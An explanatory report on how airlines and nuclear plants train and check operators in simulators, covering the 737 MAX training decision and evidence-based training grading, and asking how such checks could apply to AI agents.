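# Simulator training and competency checks as a way of assuring AI agents

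## Why operators are trained and checked instead of verified

Airlines, nuclear power stations and air traffic control services usually rely on simulator training and competency checks to establish that a person is fit to run a hazardous system. The trainee practises ordinary work and rare failures in a simulator, which imitates the aircraft, control room or radar desk. An examiner then watches the trainee handle some of those situations and decides whether they may work. Regulators license people on this basis, and licence-holders generally have to be rechecked for as long as they stay in the job. The aim is assurance, or confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in use. Engineers seek the same assurance for machines but use quite different methods. AI systems have begun to take on parts of the work of pilots, drivers and controllers, and some researchers have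 trained and tested them in ways that resemble how people are trained and tested.

### An engine failure during take-off

Before a twin-engined airliner takes off, the crew works out a decision speed, known as V1. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot can still stop on the remaining runway. At V1 or above, the pilot must continue and take off on one engine. If the right engine fails a second after V1, all the thrust comes from the left and the nose swings right. *Pilot Training and Checking* (2016), a guide for airlines from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists what the pilot has to do next: identify the failed engine, apply rudder against the swing, keep the aeroplane in line with the runway, continue the take-off, settle into a steady climb, and choose between returning and diverting.

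To keep the passengers safe, the failing engine must not wreck the aeroplane, and the pilot must respond correctly in those few seconds. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) divides responsibility along the same line. It makes the manufacturer responsible for ensuring that systems perform their intended function, and the pilot responsible for the safety of the actual flight, with that aircraft and in that day's conditions.

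### How the engine gets its approval

An aircraft engine manufacturer begins by analyzing how the engine could fail. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Standards* for aircraft engines require it to consider all the failures it can reasonably expect, including hidden faults and faults that cause others, and to estimate the probability of the serious ones. Seven effects count as "hazardous", including uncontrolled fire, debris bursting out of the engine, and an inability to shut the engine down. The predicted rate of these effects must be no higher than "extremely remote", a range from one in ten million to one in a billion engine flight hours.

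Testers then run the engine through a six-hour sequence 25 times and start it a hundred times. With the engine at take-off power, they launch a large bird at the most critical exposed part of the first row of blades at 200 knots. The bird weighs up to 3.65 kilograms, depending on the size of the intake, and nobody may touch the power lever for 15 seconds after it hits. LegalFix's *Blade containment and rotor unbalance tests* reproduces the text of another test, in which testers make the most critical compressor or fan blade break off at maximum speed, and the engine has to contain the damage without catching fire or tearing loose from its mountings.

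These tests cover the worst case that engineers can identify. Milder cases then follow from mechanics, because an engine that contains a broken blade at full speed will also contain one at half speed. The result also applies to other engines of the same design. For critical parts such as discs and shafts, the manufacturer must specify the production constraints that make each copy match, and set the number of flights after which the part is retired.

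None of this is proof. The regulators write that "absolute proof is not possible" at probabilities this low, and they accept engineering judgement and previous experience alongside sound design and testing.

Approval also doesn't mean that the engine will keep running. The Code of Federal Regulations classifies loss of thrust, if nothing else goes wrong, as a "minor" engine effect, and an engine can pass the large-bird test even if the bird stops it altogether. An approved engine can therefore fail just after V1. If the manufacturer's safety analysis relies on the crew to act, the manufacturer has to identify that action and justify relying on it. The case for the passengers' safety then depends on the pilot rather than the engine.

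### How the pilot gets approval

Engineers have no drawings of a pilot to analyse and no representative copy to test to destruction. A pilot's job is also hard to specify. The FAA observes in its automation framework that aircraft occasionally meet conditions outside those their designers and operators had in mind, and the pilot must then manage with whatever is available. A manufacturer can test only against requirements that have been written down, but an airline also wants its pilots to respond sensibly to situations that no requirement covers.

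So the industry gathers evidence about the individual. An airline selects from people who already hold a licence, a medical certificate and some flying experience. Ground school teaches them the aircraft's systems, limits and procedures, and in flight training they learn to apply that knowledge at the controls. They then take a check, a formal test of an operator's performance, usually in a simulator, that decides whether the operator may work.

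An engine failure after V1 is a standard item in an airline pilot's check. According to the FAA, the most critical engine should fail between V1 and V2, the speed at which the aeroplane can climb away safely on one engine. The examiner (the "check pilot") picks the weather and the time of day. During the climb, the pilot being checked has to hold the heading to within 5 degrees and the target speed to within 5 knots.

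If a pilot fails a manoeuvre during the check, the check pilot may suspend the check, give some training on the spot, then resume and test the manoeuvre again. The failure and the extra training both go into the pilot's record, and a pilot who has a second failure fails the check. The check pilot may also waive certain items for a pilot who is performing well, but the FAA advises against waiving anything for one who is only just meeting the standard.

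A new pilot who passes first does supervised work, flying real passengers alongside an experienced pilot. The pass also expires. According to LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*, US captains must have completed a check within the past 12 months and, within the past six, either another check or an approved simulator course. Under the eCFR, the online edition of the federal code, pilots who miss their recurrent training or their check become unqualified and must train again to requalify. Unlike approval of an engine design, which covers thousands of engines, a pilot's check covers one person for some months.

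### Three steps from a pass to the next emergency

Set out as an argument, the case for trusting a qualified operator looks like this:

1. The operator trained on a set of scenarios.
2. The operator passed a check on some of them.
3. Therefore the operator will cope with others.

A scenario is a scripted sequence of conditions and events used to train or test an operator. One example is a night departure in rain with a bird strike at a given speed. Many scenarios are built around an abnormal event, which is a failure or disturbance outside normal operation that the operator must respond to.

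The airline's files document lines 1 and 2. Line 3 matters most, but it does not follow from the other two, and how strong a claim it is depends on what "others" means. If it means the same engine failure at a different airport on a hotter day, the inference is a small one. It may also mean a combination of faults that nobody who worked on the training programme thought of. The FAA wants pilots to cope with such cases too, and its criteria include sound judgement "where specific instructions or checklist items are not published". A check pilot with a few hours in a simulator can test that only lightly.

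Engine testers face a similar gap, since the birds used in tests differ from those an engine meets in flight. But they can rank birds by weight and speed, find the blade most at risk, and infer that an engine that withstands the worst combination will withstand milder ones. Nobody has a comparable ranking of situations for people. A pilot who copes with an engine failure in a gusting crosswind may still be baffled by contradictory airspeed readings on a calm afternoon, and it is not clear that either event is harder in a sense that would let success in it stand for success in the other.

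Examiners fill the gap with a belief about people. They suppose that someone who does well on varied tasks does so because of underlying abilities, and that these abilities carry over to the next task. Such an ability is called a competency. It is broad, like decision-making, and an assessor judges it across many tasks instead of one manoeuvre at a time. A good deal of ordinary experience supports this belief about humans, but how well it holds when an operator is truly surprised is an empirical question.

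### Why rare events need simulators

Operators cannot simply learn about failures on the job, because some failures are too rare. The US limit for "major" engine effects, the class below hazardous ones, ranges from one per 100,000 engine flight hours to one per ten million. At the higher rate, a pilot who flies 24,000 hours in twin-engined aircraft over a career would meet about half an event on average. At the lower rate, roughly one pilot in two hundred would ever meet one.

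Practice in a real aeroplane is a poor substitute for simulator training. Cutting an engine just after V1 is dangerous, and the instructor can't control the weather. Under the FAA's guidance, a crosswind take-off in a real aeroplane includes gusts only if they happen to occur that day, whereas in a simulator the instructor selects them. The instructor can also stop the simulation, put the aeroplane back on the runway and fail the engine again two minutes later.

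Simulator training and checks depend on fidelity, or how closely the simulator reproduces the real system in the respects that matter for the task. A cardboard cockpit is good enough for learning where the switches are, but not for learning how an aeroplane feels to fly after an engine fails. US regulators grade aircraft simulators and let those with higher grades replace more of the training and checking done in a real aeroplane. According to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints regulations, simulators in the top two grades may be used for all but a few items of an airline pilot's flight training and checking. The main exceptions are the early period of operating experience and the line check, which assesses the pilot's routine flying.

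The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 showed the industry how dangerous poor simulator fidelity can be. A relief valve stuck open, cooling water escaped from the reactor system, and the pressure fell. But the water level rose in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the pressure, and the operators took this to mean that the system held too much water. They cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water, and part of the reactor core melted.

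That October, the president's commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, reported that simulator training had not prepared the operators for accidents with several failures at once. The simulator they had trained on could not even reproduce the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell, as happened in the accident.

In *Three Mile Island* (1980), the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed eight investigations of the 1979 reactor accident. It reported that most investigators blamed a combination of equipment malfunctions, inadequate operator training, poor design and inadequate procedures, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had known about many of these deficiencies for some time. Reactor simulators existed before the accident, but it made them more important. US power stations went on to acquire simulators of their own control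 rooms, and the regulator added a simulator test to the examination for an operator's licence.

### Where an AI agent fits

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps, rather than only answering questions. Suppose one does the work of the pilot in the engine failure, or of the controller who clears a path for the aeroplane to return. The agent is a product with a manufacturer, and the FAA tells designers to regard automation as a tool, not a person. It would therefore seem that the agent should be verified, as the engine is.

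Many such agents are learned systems, meaning their behaviour comes from training on data or experience rather than from hand-written rules. An engine maker can go through the parts and ask how each might fail, but the developer of a large learned system mostly cannot say what any one of the millions or billions of numerical settings produced by training does.

The FAA reserves the word "autonomous" for automation that performs a task without supervision and leaves the pilot no means of performing it. Since nobody can step in, such automation must reliably identify and carry out the appropriate behaviour in all possible operational conditions, and no test programme can cover them all.

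An AI agent that does an operator's job cannot be approved the way an engine is, for the same two reasons that a pilot cannot. Nobody can work out its behaviour from a design, and nobody can list in advance everything it will meet. The comparison with pilots also suggests itself because an agent can be trained and checked in similar ways. Developers can run it through far more simulated failures than any person could sit through, and an examiner can give it the same check and mark it on the same form.

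The third step makes an assumption about generalization, the machine-learning term for how a person or learned system behaves in situations that differ from those in training. Researchers measure generalization with held-out scenarios, which are test scenarios that they keep out of training and hide from the person or system being trained. Otherwise, a system could score perfectly by memorising the answers.

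Airline checks are much less strict on this point. A published regulation includes the engine failure after V1, every candidate knows it is coming, and an experienced captain will have practised it in the simulator many times. The industry can accept this as long as people who learn the manoeuvre also learn something more general. Someone would have to show that the same is true of a learned system.

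## Type ratings for airline pilots

A pilot who holds an airline pilot's licence still needs a type rating to fly an airliner. A type rating is a qualification to fly one particular type of aircraft, so a Boeing 737 pilot who moves to the Airbus A320 has to earn another. The eCFR's *Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements* requires a type rating for the captain of any large aircraft, any jet aeroplane, any powered-lift aircraft (one that can take off vertically and then cruise on wings) and any other aircraft the FAA specifies. "Large" means a maximum take-off weight above 12,500 pounds, or about 5,700 kilograms. Singer, in *Mentor Matters*, a column for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), notes that this includes the propeller-driven Douglas DC-3. At US airlines the first officer, the second of the two pilots, also needs the rating.

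The European Union's licensing rules, known as Part-FCL, require a class or type rating for every aeroplane. A single class rating covers a group of simple aeroplanes, such as those with one piston engine. More complex aeroplanes each need their own type rating.

Weight and engine type are crude measures of how hard an aircraft is to learn, but they are easy to apply. Most light aeroplanes are alike enough that a pilot who has learned on one can fly another after a little instruction. Airliners differ more, and in ways that matter most when something breaks, so a habit that is right in one cockpit can be useless or harmful in another. In normal operation, the A320's computers trim the aeroplane, adjusting the tail so that the aeroplane holds its attitude without steady pressure on the controls. A 737 pilot flying by hand trims with a switch.

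### From the classroom to the line

Suppose a US airline hires a first officer for its 737s. She has the 1,500 flying hours that an airline pilot's licence normally requires, nearly all in small propeller aeroplanes.

She starts in ground school. By the end of it, she must be able to explain the systems listed in the FAA's *Airline Transport Pilot and Type Rating Airplane Airman Certification Standards* (2024), including the fuel, hydraulic, electrical and trim systems and the automatic protections against flying too slowly or at too steep an angle to the air. She must also know the information about them in the aircraft's manual. An examiner has few other sources for questions, so a system missing from the manual will probably be missing from the test too.

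Simulator sessions come next. The airline's approved programme sets a number of hours, but a pilot who progresses well, has an instructor's recommendation and passes the flight check does not have to complete them all. Under the eCFR, if 20 per cent of the pilots who take such checks at a training base over six months fail, the airline cannot use this exception there until the FAA finds that the training has improved.

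The practical test comes next, with numerical limits for most of the flying. Under the FAA (2019) standards, the candidate had to fly a steep turn at 45 degrees of bank on instruments alone, staying within 100 feet of the starting height and 10 knots of the starting speed. On a hand-flown precision approach with one engine out, the needles that show deviation from the correct path could move no more than a quarter of full scale. The wheels had to touch down between 250 feet short of the runway's aiming-point markings and 500 feet beyond them. A newer edition of the standards came into force on 31 May 2024.

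After a simulated engine failure, Europe's Part-FCL allows a heading error of 10 degrees and a speed between 5 knots below the target and 10 above, while the FAA allows 5 degrees and 5 knots. Under these limits, a pilot whose heading drifted by 8 degrees would pass in Europe and fail in the United States. The limits are conventions about good flying, and nobody has shown that flying becomes unsafe at 5 degrees or at 10. They also don't measure judgement, which is one reason some airlines now grade broad competencies as well.

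Once she has the rating, she begins flying passengers under supervision. The eCFR requires 25 hours of this for a pilot new to jets, over at least four flights, and she must be the one flying on at least two of them. She then has to reach 100 hours on the type within 120 days of her test, to consolidate her new skills before they fade. The FAA still treats her differently from a pilot with more experience on the type. Until she has those 100 hours, her captain must make the take-offs and landings in several kinds of difficult conditions, including crosswinds above 15 knots and runways with snow or slush, unless the captain is a check pilot. The airline also can't pair two beginners, since one of the two pilots needs at least 75 hours on the type.

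### Staying qualified

The interval between checks depends on which seat a pilot occupies and whether they work in the US or Europe. The US columns below follow the eCFR, and the European column gives the conventional scheme under EU rules.

| | US captain | US first officer | European airline pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator check | Every 12 months, plus a further check or a simulator course every 6 | Every 24 months, or a course built around a simulated airline flight; plus a check or simulator course every 12 | Every 6 months |
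| Line check on an ordinary flight | Every 12 months | None required | Every 12 months |
| Recent flying on the type | 3 take-offs and landings in 90 days | Same | Same |

As worded, the American rule lets a first officer take a training course instead of a check every time a check is due. European rules give first officers and captains the same schedule.

A pilot who has not made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days must make three with a check pilot watching, one of them with a simulated failure of the most critical engine.

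Captains of privately operated jets come under a separate rule, described in AOPA's *Pilot proficiency checks*. They must take a check every 12 months, though those who fly several types may go up to 24 months without one in a particular type. A check taken a month early or late counts as on time, according to the text reproduced in *FAR Decoded*, a guide to the regulations from the training company Angle of Attack.

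### A rating earned without leaving the ground

The new first officer may have passed her test without ever having flown a 737. For many years US rules allowed simulators only as a supplement to training in the aircraft. In 1980 the regulator began to let airlines use better simulators for a growing share of training and checking, and the best simulators for all of it, according to the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006).

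The FAA's simulator grades run from A, the lowest, to D. Levels A and B need a cab that moves in at least three ways, such as pitching, rolling and rising and falling. Levels C and D need all six movements and a wider view outside, and Level D adds realistic sounds and vibrations. A Level B simulator is enough for the three landings required in 90 days, but taking the whole type rating test in a simulator requires Level C or D.

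Under the eCFR's *Use of a flight simulator and flight training device*, a candidate for a jet rating who tests only in a simulator also needs relevant experience, such as a rating on another jet of the same class or 2,000 flying hours with 500 of them in turbine-powered aeroplanes. A new first officer who has neither can either fly five items in a real 737, including a normal take-off and a normal landing, or take the rating with a restriction that bars her from acting as captain. The restriction doesn't affect her work as a first officer. If she takes the restricted rating, the first real 737 she flies may well be carrying passengers. She can have the restriction lifted after 25 hours of performing the captain's duties while a fully rated captain watches.

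European rules are stricter for beginners. Part-FCL allows "zero flight time" training in a Level D simulator only for pilots with 500 hours or 100 flights on comparable jets. Other pilots must practise take-offs and landings in the aircraft before they carry passengers.

All of this relies on the simulator behaving like the aeroplane. Regulators can check that by comparing the two directly, which they cannot do with a pilot. The eCFR's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* sets out the method. The aircraft's manufacturer makes test flights and records the control inputs, the weather, the aeroplane's weight and balance, and its response. The simulator's operator then reproduces those conditions and compares the simulator's response with the aeroplane's. For an engine failure on take-off, the numerical tables attached to the rules allow the simulator's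 airspeed to differ from the recorded flight by at most 3 knots and its heading by at most 3 degrees, which are tighter margins than those applied to the pilot.

Pilots qualified on the aircraft then fly the simulator and judge whether it feels right, since a simulator can match the recorded curves and still feel wrong to fly. The operator repeats the measured tests every year and, within the 24 hours before each use, checks that the simulator works. Moving the simulator to another building, even a nearby one, cancels its approval.

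But the comparison can be no more accurate than the flight data. The pilots' judgement covers the normal operating envelope (the range of speeds and attitudes in ordinary flight), and simulators have performed worse in full stalls. A simulator for a new model may enter service with interim approval, based on predicted data that the manufacturer has checked against a limited set of test flights. If better data become available, the operator has ten days to tell the FAA and 45 days to say when it will use them or why it won't.

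### When a changed aircraft is still the same type

Manufacturers keep altering their aircraft, so regulators need a rule for when an old rating stops covering a new version. Developers face a similar question when they update an AI model that has already passed its tests. For pilots' licences, US regulations define a type as a make and basic model, plus any modifications that leave its handling and flight characteristics unchanged. A strict reading would split many airliner families into separate types, because nearly every stretched fuselage or heavier engine changes the handling a little. In practice, the FAA asks whether pilots of the old version can manage the new one and how much training they need.

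A group of FAA pilots called a Flight Standardization Board makes the assessment. In one of its tests, pilots who are qualified on the existing aircraft fly a set of manoeuvres in the new one without any training on its handling. If they cannot do so safely, the new version gets its own type rating. If they can, the board chooses a level of differences training, which teaches only what has changed:

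- Level A is self-study, such as a printed bulletin.
- Level B adds teaching aids, typically a computer course.
- Level C needs a device on which pilots can practise using a system.
- Level D needs a device on which they can practise flying manoeuvres.
- Level E needs a full simulator or the aircraft, and normally means a new type rating.

European regulators separate variants that need only familiarisation, meaning extra knowledge, from those that also need training on a device or in the aircraft.

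The board's decision has large financial consequences. Training for a new rating takes pilots off the roster for weeks, and an airline may end up with two groups who cannot swap aircraft. A computer course takes a few hours at most, and the pilots can then fly both versions in the same week. The eCFR also waives separate supervised flying for variations within one type, so a pilot who has only read about the new version may go straight to flying passengers in it. The Boeing 737 MAX entered service on these terms in 2017.

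### The training decision on the Boeing 737 MAX

All versions of the Boeing 737, which first flew in 1967, share one US type rating. When Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, it promised airlines that pilots of the previous generation, the 737 NG, would need no simulator training to fly it. In September 2020, the US House of Representatives' transportation committee reported that Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aeroplane if NG pilots did need simulator training.

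The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the aeroplane handle more like its predecessor. If the wing met the air at too steep an angle while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS swivelled the horizontal tail, or stabilizer, to push the nose down. On each flight, it relied on a single sensor to measure that angle.

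As first designed, MCAS could operate only at high speed and moved the stabilizer by at most about 0.6 degrees. During flight testing Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The FAA's training specialists did not learn of the change. In August 2016 they provisionally settled on Level B, and their final report, in July 2017, confirmed it without mentioning MCAS. Boeing admitted in a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived those specialists about the system. As a result, the manuals and training materials of US airlines left it out. (The government prosecuted one of the two pilots for fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.)

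Pilots therefore took a computer course that covered the new displays and engines but not MCAS, the software that could move the stabilizer without their input. Boeing argued that they didn't need to know about it because a malfunction would move the stabilizer when it shouldn't, and every 737 pilot had already learned to handle a runaway stabilizer by switching off the electric trim and turning the trim wheel by hand.

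On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. One control column began shaking, which normally warns of a stall, and the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and heights. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain trimmed it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aeroplane hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In its final report of October 2019, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training as a contributing factor.

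The best evidence for Boeing's view is that a different crew, flying the same aeroplane the evening before, met the same fault, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. But that crew tried other things first, and a third pilot happened to be in the cockpit to help. The House committee also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator in 2012, and called the outcome catastrophic.

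The US National Transportation Safety Board explained in September 2019 why Boeing's own tests had been so reassuring. Boeing's engineers had made the simulator's stabilizer move as MCAS would move it, but they had not simulated the failed sensor. Their test pilots saw one symptom, which matched a procedure they knew. The Lion Air crew saw that symptom among several alarms, some of which pointed to other procedures. In terms of the earlier argument for trusting a qualified operator, Boeing had inferred that pilots trained on one failure would cope with another, then tested that inference on a case easier than the real one.

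Telling pilots about MCAS did not prevent a second accident. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for such a failure to the flight manual, and Boeing described the system to the airlines. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 met a similar sensor failure. They switched off the electric trim, but by then the aeroplane was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS acted again, and all 157 people on board died. US investigators argued that the crew could still have recovered by managing the aeroplane better, including its thrust, and that the Ethiopian report gave this too little weight. If they were right, the accident is a further argument for practice, because a written procedure had not been enough for the crew to handle the failure.

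Even simulator training might not have helped. In May 2019 Boeing acknowledged that the software in MAX simulators could not reproduce some flight conditions, including how hard the trim wheel became to turn. A pilot who practised the procedure in one of these simulators could have wrongly concluded that it was easy.

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States and somewhat longer in Europe. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and can never overpower a pilot pulling on the control column. In September 2020 airline pilots from several countries flew the proposed training in a simulator near London, while American, European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators assessed it. When the FAA cleared the aeroplane to return that November, it kept the shared type rating but required every MAX pilot to complete a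 simulator session before flying it. The exercises included an MCAS activation, a runaway stabilizer with the wheel turned by hand, and a false sensor reading during take-off that made the airspeed displays unreliable.

A captain who qualified on the 737 in 2010 held the same rating throughout, while the FAA first required a computer course before she flew a MAX and later required simulator training. The words on a licence are a poor guide to what its holder can do. The training and checks can support a narrower claim, that the pilot was competent on a particular aircraft, as it was configured and described to her at the time, and recently enough for the skill to have lasted. European licences come closer to reflecting this, since the type rating expires after a year unless the pilot passes another check. An American rating has no expiry date, and the time limit is in the airline's training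 records.

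## Evidence-based training for airline pilots

For decades, airlines rechecked their pilots in the simulator on much the same manoeuvres, such as an engine failure just after V1, a rejected take-off, and a go-around (an abandoned landing) with one engine out. Evidence-based training (EBT) is a newer form of recurrent training. Its designers used accident and operational data to choose what pilots practise, and instructors grade the pilot's competencies instead of marking each manoeuvre.

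The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explained the change in its *Explanatory Note to Decision 2021/002/R* (2021). Aircraft have become steadily more reliable, but accidents still happen, even to aeroplanes that are working properly, and the next one may be of a kind nobody foresaw. The traditional check had pilots fly a go-around with a failed engine, which is rare. Ordinary go-arounds, with every engine working, carry their own risk, because a lightly loaded airliner accelerates and climbs so quickly that the crew can lose track of its speed and pitch. In 2013 French accident investigators asked EASA to make sure that pilots practised these often enough.

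The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, began work in 2007 on what became evidence-based training (EBT). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, endorsed EBT in 2013 and published it as Doc 9995, the *Manual of Evidence-based Training*. European airlines could adopt a "mixed" form from 2015, which kept the existing proficiency checks. Since a rule change in December 2020, they can also adopt a "baseline" form, which can replace those checks. Airlines choose whether to adopt EBT. US airlines have an older alternative, the Advanced Qualification Program, which focuses on the narrower skills that make up each flying task, according to Halldale's *Clearing the Confusion About AQP, CBTA, & EBT*.

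### How accidents become training topics

IATA published its evidence in 2014 and described the method again in an update, *Data Report for Evidence-Based Training Amendment (2021)*. For the 2014 report, 27 pilots reviewed 3,045 accident and incident reports from 1962 to 2010, looking for 40 factors such as crosswind, fatigue and mismanaged automation. Two pilots analysed each report, and a team of three settled their disagreements.

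Accident reports contain little about the errors that crews make and then correct, so IATA also used data from normal flying. According to *Evidence-Based Training*, a presentation for ICAO (Robeck, 2014), this data came from more than 3 million recorded flights and from observers who watched crews on over 9,000 flights at more than 50 airlines.

To rank the factors found in accidents, IATA multiplied how often each one occurred by how serious the results were. Fatal accidents had a weight of 5, other accidents 3 and incidents 1. The 2021 update applied the same formula to more recent reports. In the newest generation of jets, errors in manual handling came top. Their frequencies, adjusted for the number of flights, were 2.32 per cent for fatal accidents, 11.59 for non-fatal ones and 7.53 for incidents:

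(5 × 2.32 + 3 × 11.59 + 1 × 7.53) ÷ 20 ≈ 2.7

Dividing by 20 only rescales the answer. Errors in callouts, the standard phrases pilots use to alert each other, came second with 2.2. IATA chose the weights to match the five-point scale of a pilot survey, so the exact order depends partly on that choice.

The first report also considered how much training could have helped, since there is little point in using simulator time on hazards that pilots can do nothing about. IATA's working group left this factor out of the 2021 ranking because it depended too much on the analysts' opinions. The new data still largely supported the original priorities.

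The results differ between generations of aircraft, so each generation has its own timetable. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's version of the rules, *AMC1 ORO.FC.232 EBT programme assessment and training topics*, "A" topics appear in every training module, "B" topics in every cycle and "C" topics at least once every three years. A cycle normally lasts a year and contains two modules.

The CAA's *AMC2 ORO.FC.232 EBT programme assessment and training topics* covers generation 4 jets, which include the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 787. It lists engine failure between V1 and V2 as a B topic and emergency descent as a C topic. The A topics include go-arounds with all engines working, bad weather, automation and manual flying. Rejected take-offs are a B topic for these jets but an A topic for generation 3 turboprops, according to the CAA's *AMC4 ORO.FC.232 EBT programme assessment and training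 topics*.

The regulator suggests scenarios for each topic. In one, the cabin crew hear water running below the forward galley, and the leak then causes electronic failures. In another, the satellite navigation fails before the approach, the aeroplane's calculated position drifts, and a terrain alert sounds.

The ranking can cover only hazards that have already appeared in the data, so EBT relies on the competencies to prepare pilots for accidents that nobody foresaw.

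### Nine competencies

The EBT framework divides a pilot's work into nine competencies. Each has a list of observable behaviours, which are actions that an assessor can see and treat as evidence of the competency. Most of the examples below come from the CAA's desired outcomes for its training topics.

| Competency | Example of a behaviour |
|---|---|
| Application of procedures | Confirms an altitude with the controller when in doubt |
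| Application of knowledge | Uses the relationship between attitude, speed and thrust |
| Flight path management, manual | Spots deviations by scanning the instruments |
| Flight path management, automation | Keeps track of which mode the autopilot is in |
| Communication | States plans and clears up ambiguities |
| Leadership and teamwork | Uses authority to keep the crew on the task |
| Problem-solving and decision-making | Considers alternatives before choosing |
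| Situation awareness | Anticipates how the situation will change |
| Workload management | Prioritises, delegates and accepts help |

The last five used to be called non-technical skills. Traditional checks mainly measured handling, automation and procedures, and a pilot could stay within all the checks' numerical limits while ignoring a worried colleague.

### What happens in a module

A module usually takes two days in the simulator and has three phases. In the evaluation phase, the crew fly a realistic mission, though not always a whole flight, while the instructor watches and takes notes. The instructor then grades each competency over the whole phase.

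The manoeuvres training phase keeps up skills that depend on practised movements. A pilot might fly an engine failure after V1, and the exercise ends once the aeroplane is climbing steadily at the right speed. The instructor grades only the few competencies that a pilot can demonstrate in such an exercise and leaves the rest blank.

Scenario-based training is the longest phase, in which the crew handles a variety of developing situations. It concentrates on weaknesses found in the evaluation, and the instructor can coach. In baseline EBT, a pilot who is still below the minimum standard in any competency after this training must stop flying passengers until they have trained further and passed another assessment.

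EASA's *EBT Manual* (2024) tells instructors to observe, record, classify and assess, in that order. During the session they note only what was better or worse than normal. Afterwards they match their notes to behaviours and competencies, then ask the crew what was going on, and assign a numerical grade last. According to EASA, some instructors choose a grade first and then look for behaviours to justify it.

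### Grading a missed altitude

Grades run from 1 to 5. The usual method, the VENN model, bases the grade on how many of a competency's behaviours the pilot showed, how often the pilot showed them when the situation called for them, and the outcome. The first two together indicate how well the pilot did. The wording below condenses the CAA's *GM2 ORO.FC.231(d)(1) Evidence-based training*.

| Grade | How many behaviours | How often | Outcome |
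|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Almost all, to a high standard | Always | Safety and efficiency enhanced |
| 4 | Most | Regularly | Safe operation |
| 3 | Many | Regularly | Safe operation |
| 2 | Some | Only occasionally | No unsafe situation |
| 1 | Few or none | Rarely | Unsafe situation |

In an invented example, an A320 crew are descending to 3,000 feet before their final approach when the controller changes the runway. The first officer, who is flying on autopilot, looks down to reprogram the flight computer. The instructor has set the simulator so that the autopilot does not level off at 3,000 feet. At 2,700 feet the first officer notices, says so, disconnects the autopilot and climbs smoothly back to 3,000 feet, while the captain tells the controller.

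For automation, the instructor can rule out a 1 because the aeroplane lost some of its safety margin but the first officer recovered before the situation became unsafe. He had stopped watching what the autopilot was doing, which rules out a 5 and makes a 4 unlikely. If he handled the automation well during the rest of the phase, he gets a 3 rather than a 2. The same incident might help him earn a 4 for both manual flying and communication. EASA's manual uses much the same reasoning for a crew who select the wrong altitude, and says that no formula can replace an overall judgement.

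In the debriefing, the first officer says he felt rushed by the runway change and never thought to ask for more time. That suggests a problem with workload management, and another instructor might give the low grade for that instead. EASA notes that some instructors attribute almost every deficiency to procedures or knowledge.

The grade also depends on the scenario. EASA wants instructors to grade what happened, as far as possible, and not what might have happened. This keeps instructors from marking pilots down for hypothetical accidents, but it also lets luck affect the grade. Missing the altitude by 300 feet is a recoverable slip over flat ground, but the same error could create an unsafe situation and result in a grade of 1 if there is a hill below the approach path.

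### Whether instructors agree

In *Position Evidence Based Training* (2025), the German pilots' association Vereinigung Cockpit supports evidence-based training (EBT) on condition that airlines keep to its original character. The association objects to leaving the meaning of "unsafe situation" to an examiner's discretion and would prefer the term "technical outcome", which it considers clearly defined. Because EBT lets instructors find a pilot "not competent" in many more respects than before, the association wants much better agreement among instructors. It also wants only pilots who currently fly the same aircraft type for the same airline to decide whether a colleague returns to the line.

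Vereinigung Cockpit and EASA also differ over what the grades are for. The association regards EBT mainly as a way to find weaknesses across a whole fleet, with an individual's grades as one piece of the evidence. Under EASA's manual, instructors follow each pilot's progress from module to module and tailor the training to it.

Regulators require every airline using EBT to run an instructor concordance assurance programme, "concordance" being EASA's word for agreement between graders. In a typical exercise, instructors all grade the same video of a crew, and the airline compares their grades with those of a core group. Over three years, the videos have to cover every competency at two or more levels of performance, and no instructor should see the same material twice in that time. The outliers described in EASA's manual include instructors who are too strict and those who are too lenient.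 An instructor who strays far from the standard may need retraining before grading again.

The percentage of grades on which instructors agree can overstate their consistency, because most grades in practice are 3s and 4s. Suppose two instructors each give a 3 to 70 per cent of pilots and a 4 to the rest. If they assigned those grades at random, they would still agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics EASA suggests, corrects for this chance agreement. If the two actually agree on 79 per cent of pilots, kappa is (79 − 58) ÷ (100 − 58), or 0.5, which means their agreement beyond chance is half the maximum possible.

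EASA sets no minimum score. Airlines propose their own measures and thresholds, and their national authority agrees them, according to consultants working for the agency (Ramsdale, Lintott and colleagues, 2024, *Standardised metrics and methods for instructor concordance assurance*). An airline must also run its programme for two years under mixed EBT before it can move to baseline EBT.

The grades that matter most for safety, 1 (the pilot is removed from line flying) and 2 (the pilot gets extra training), are rare. Ramsdale and colleagues therefore suggest analysing the 3s and 4s from simulator sessions and inferring how instructors behave across the rest of the scale. That seems optimistic, since an instructor who can tell adequate from good may still hesitate to fail a colleague. The video exercises are a better test because the airline can include as many poor performances as it likes.

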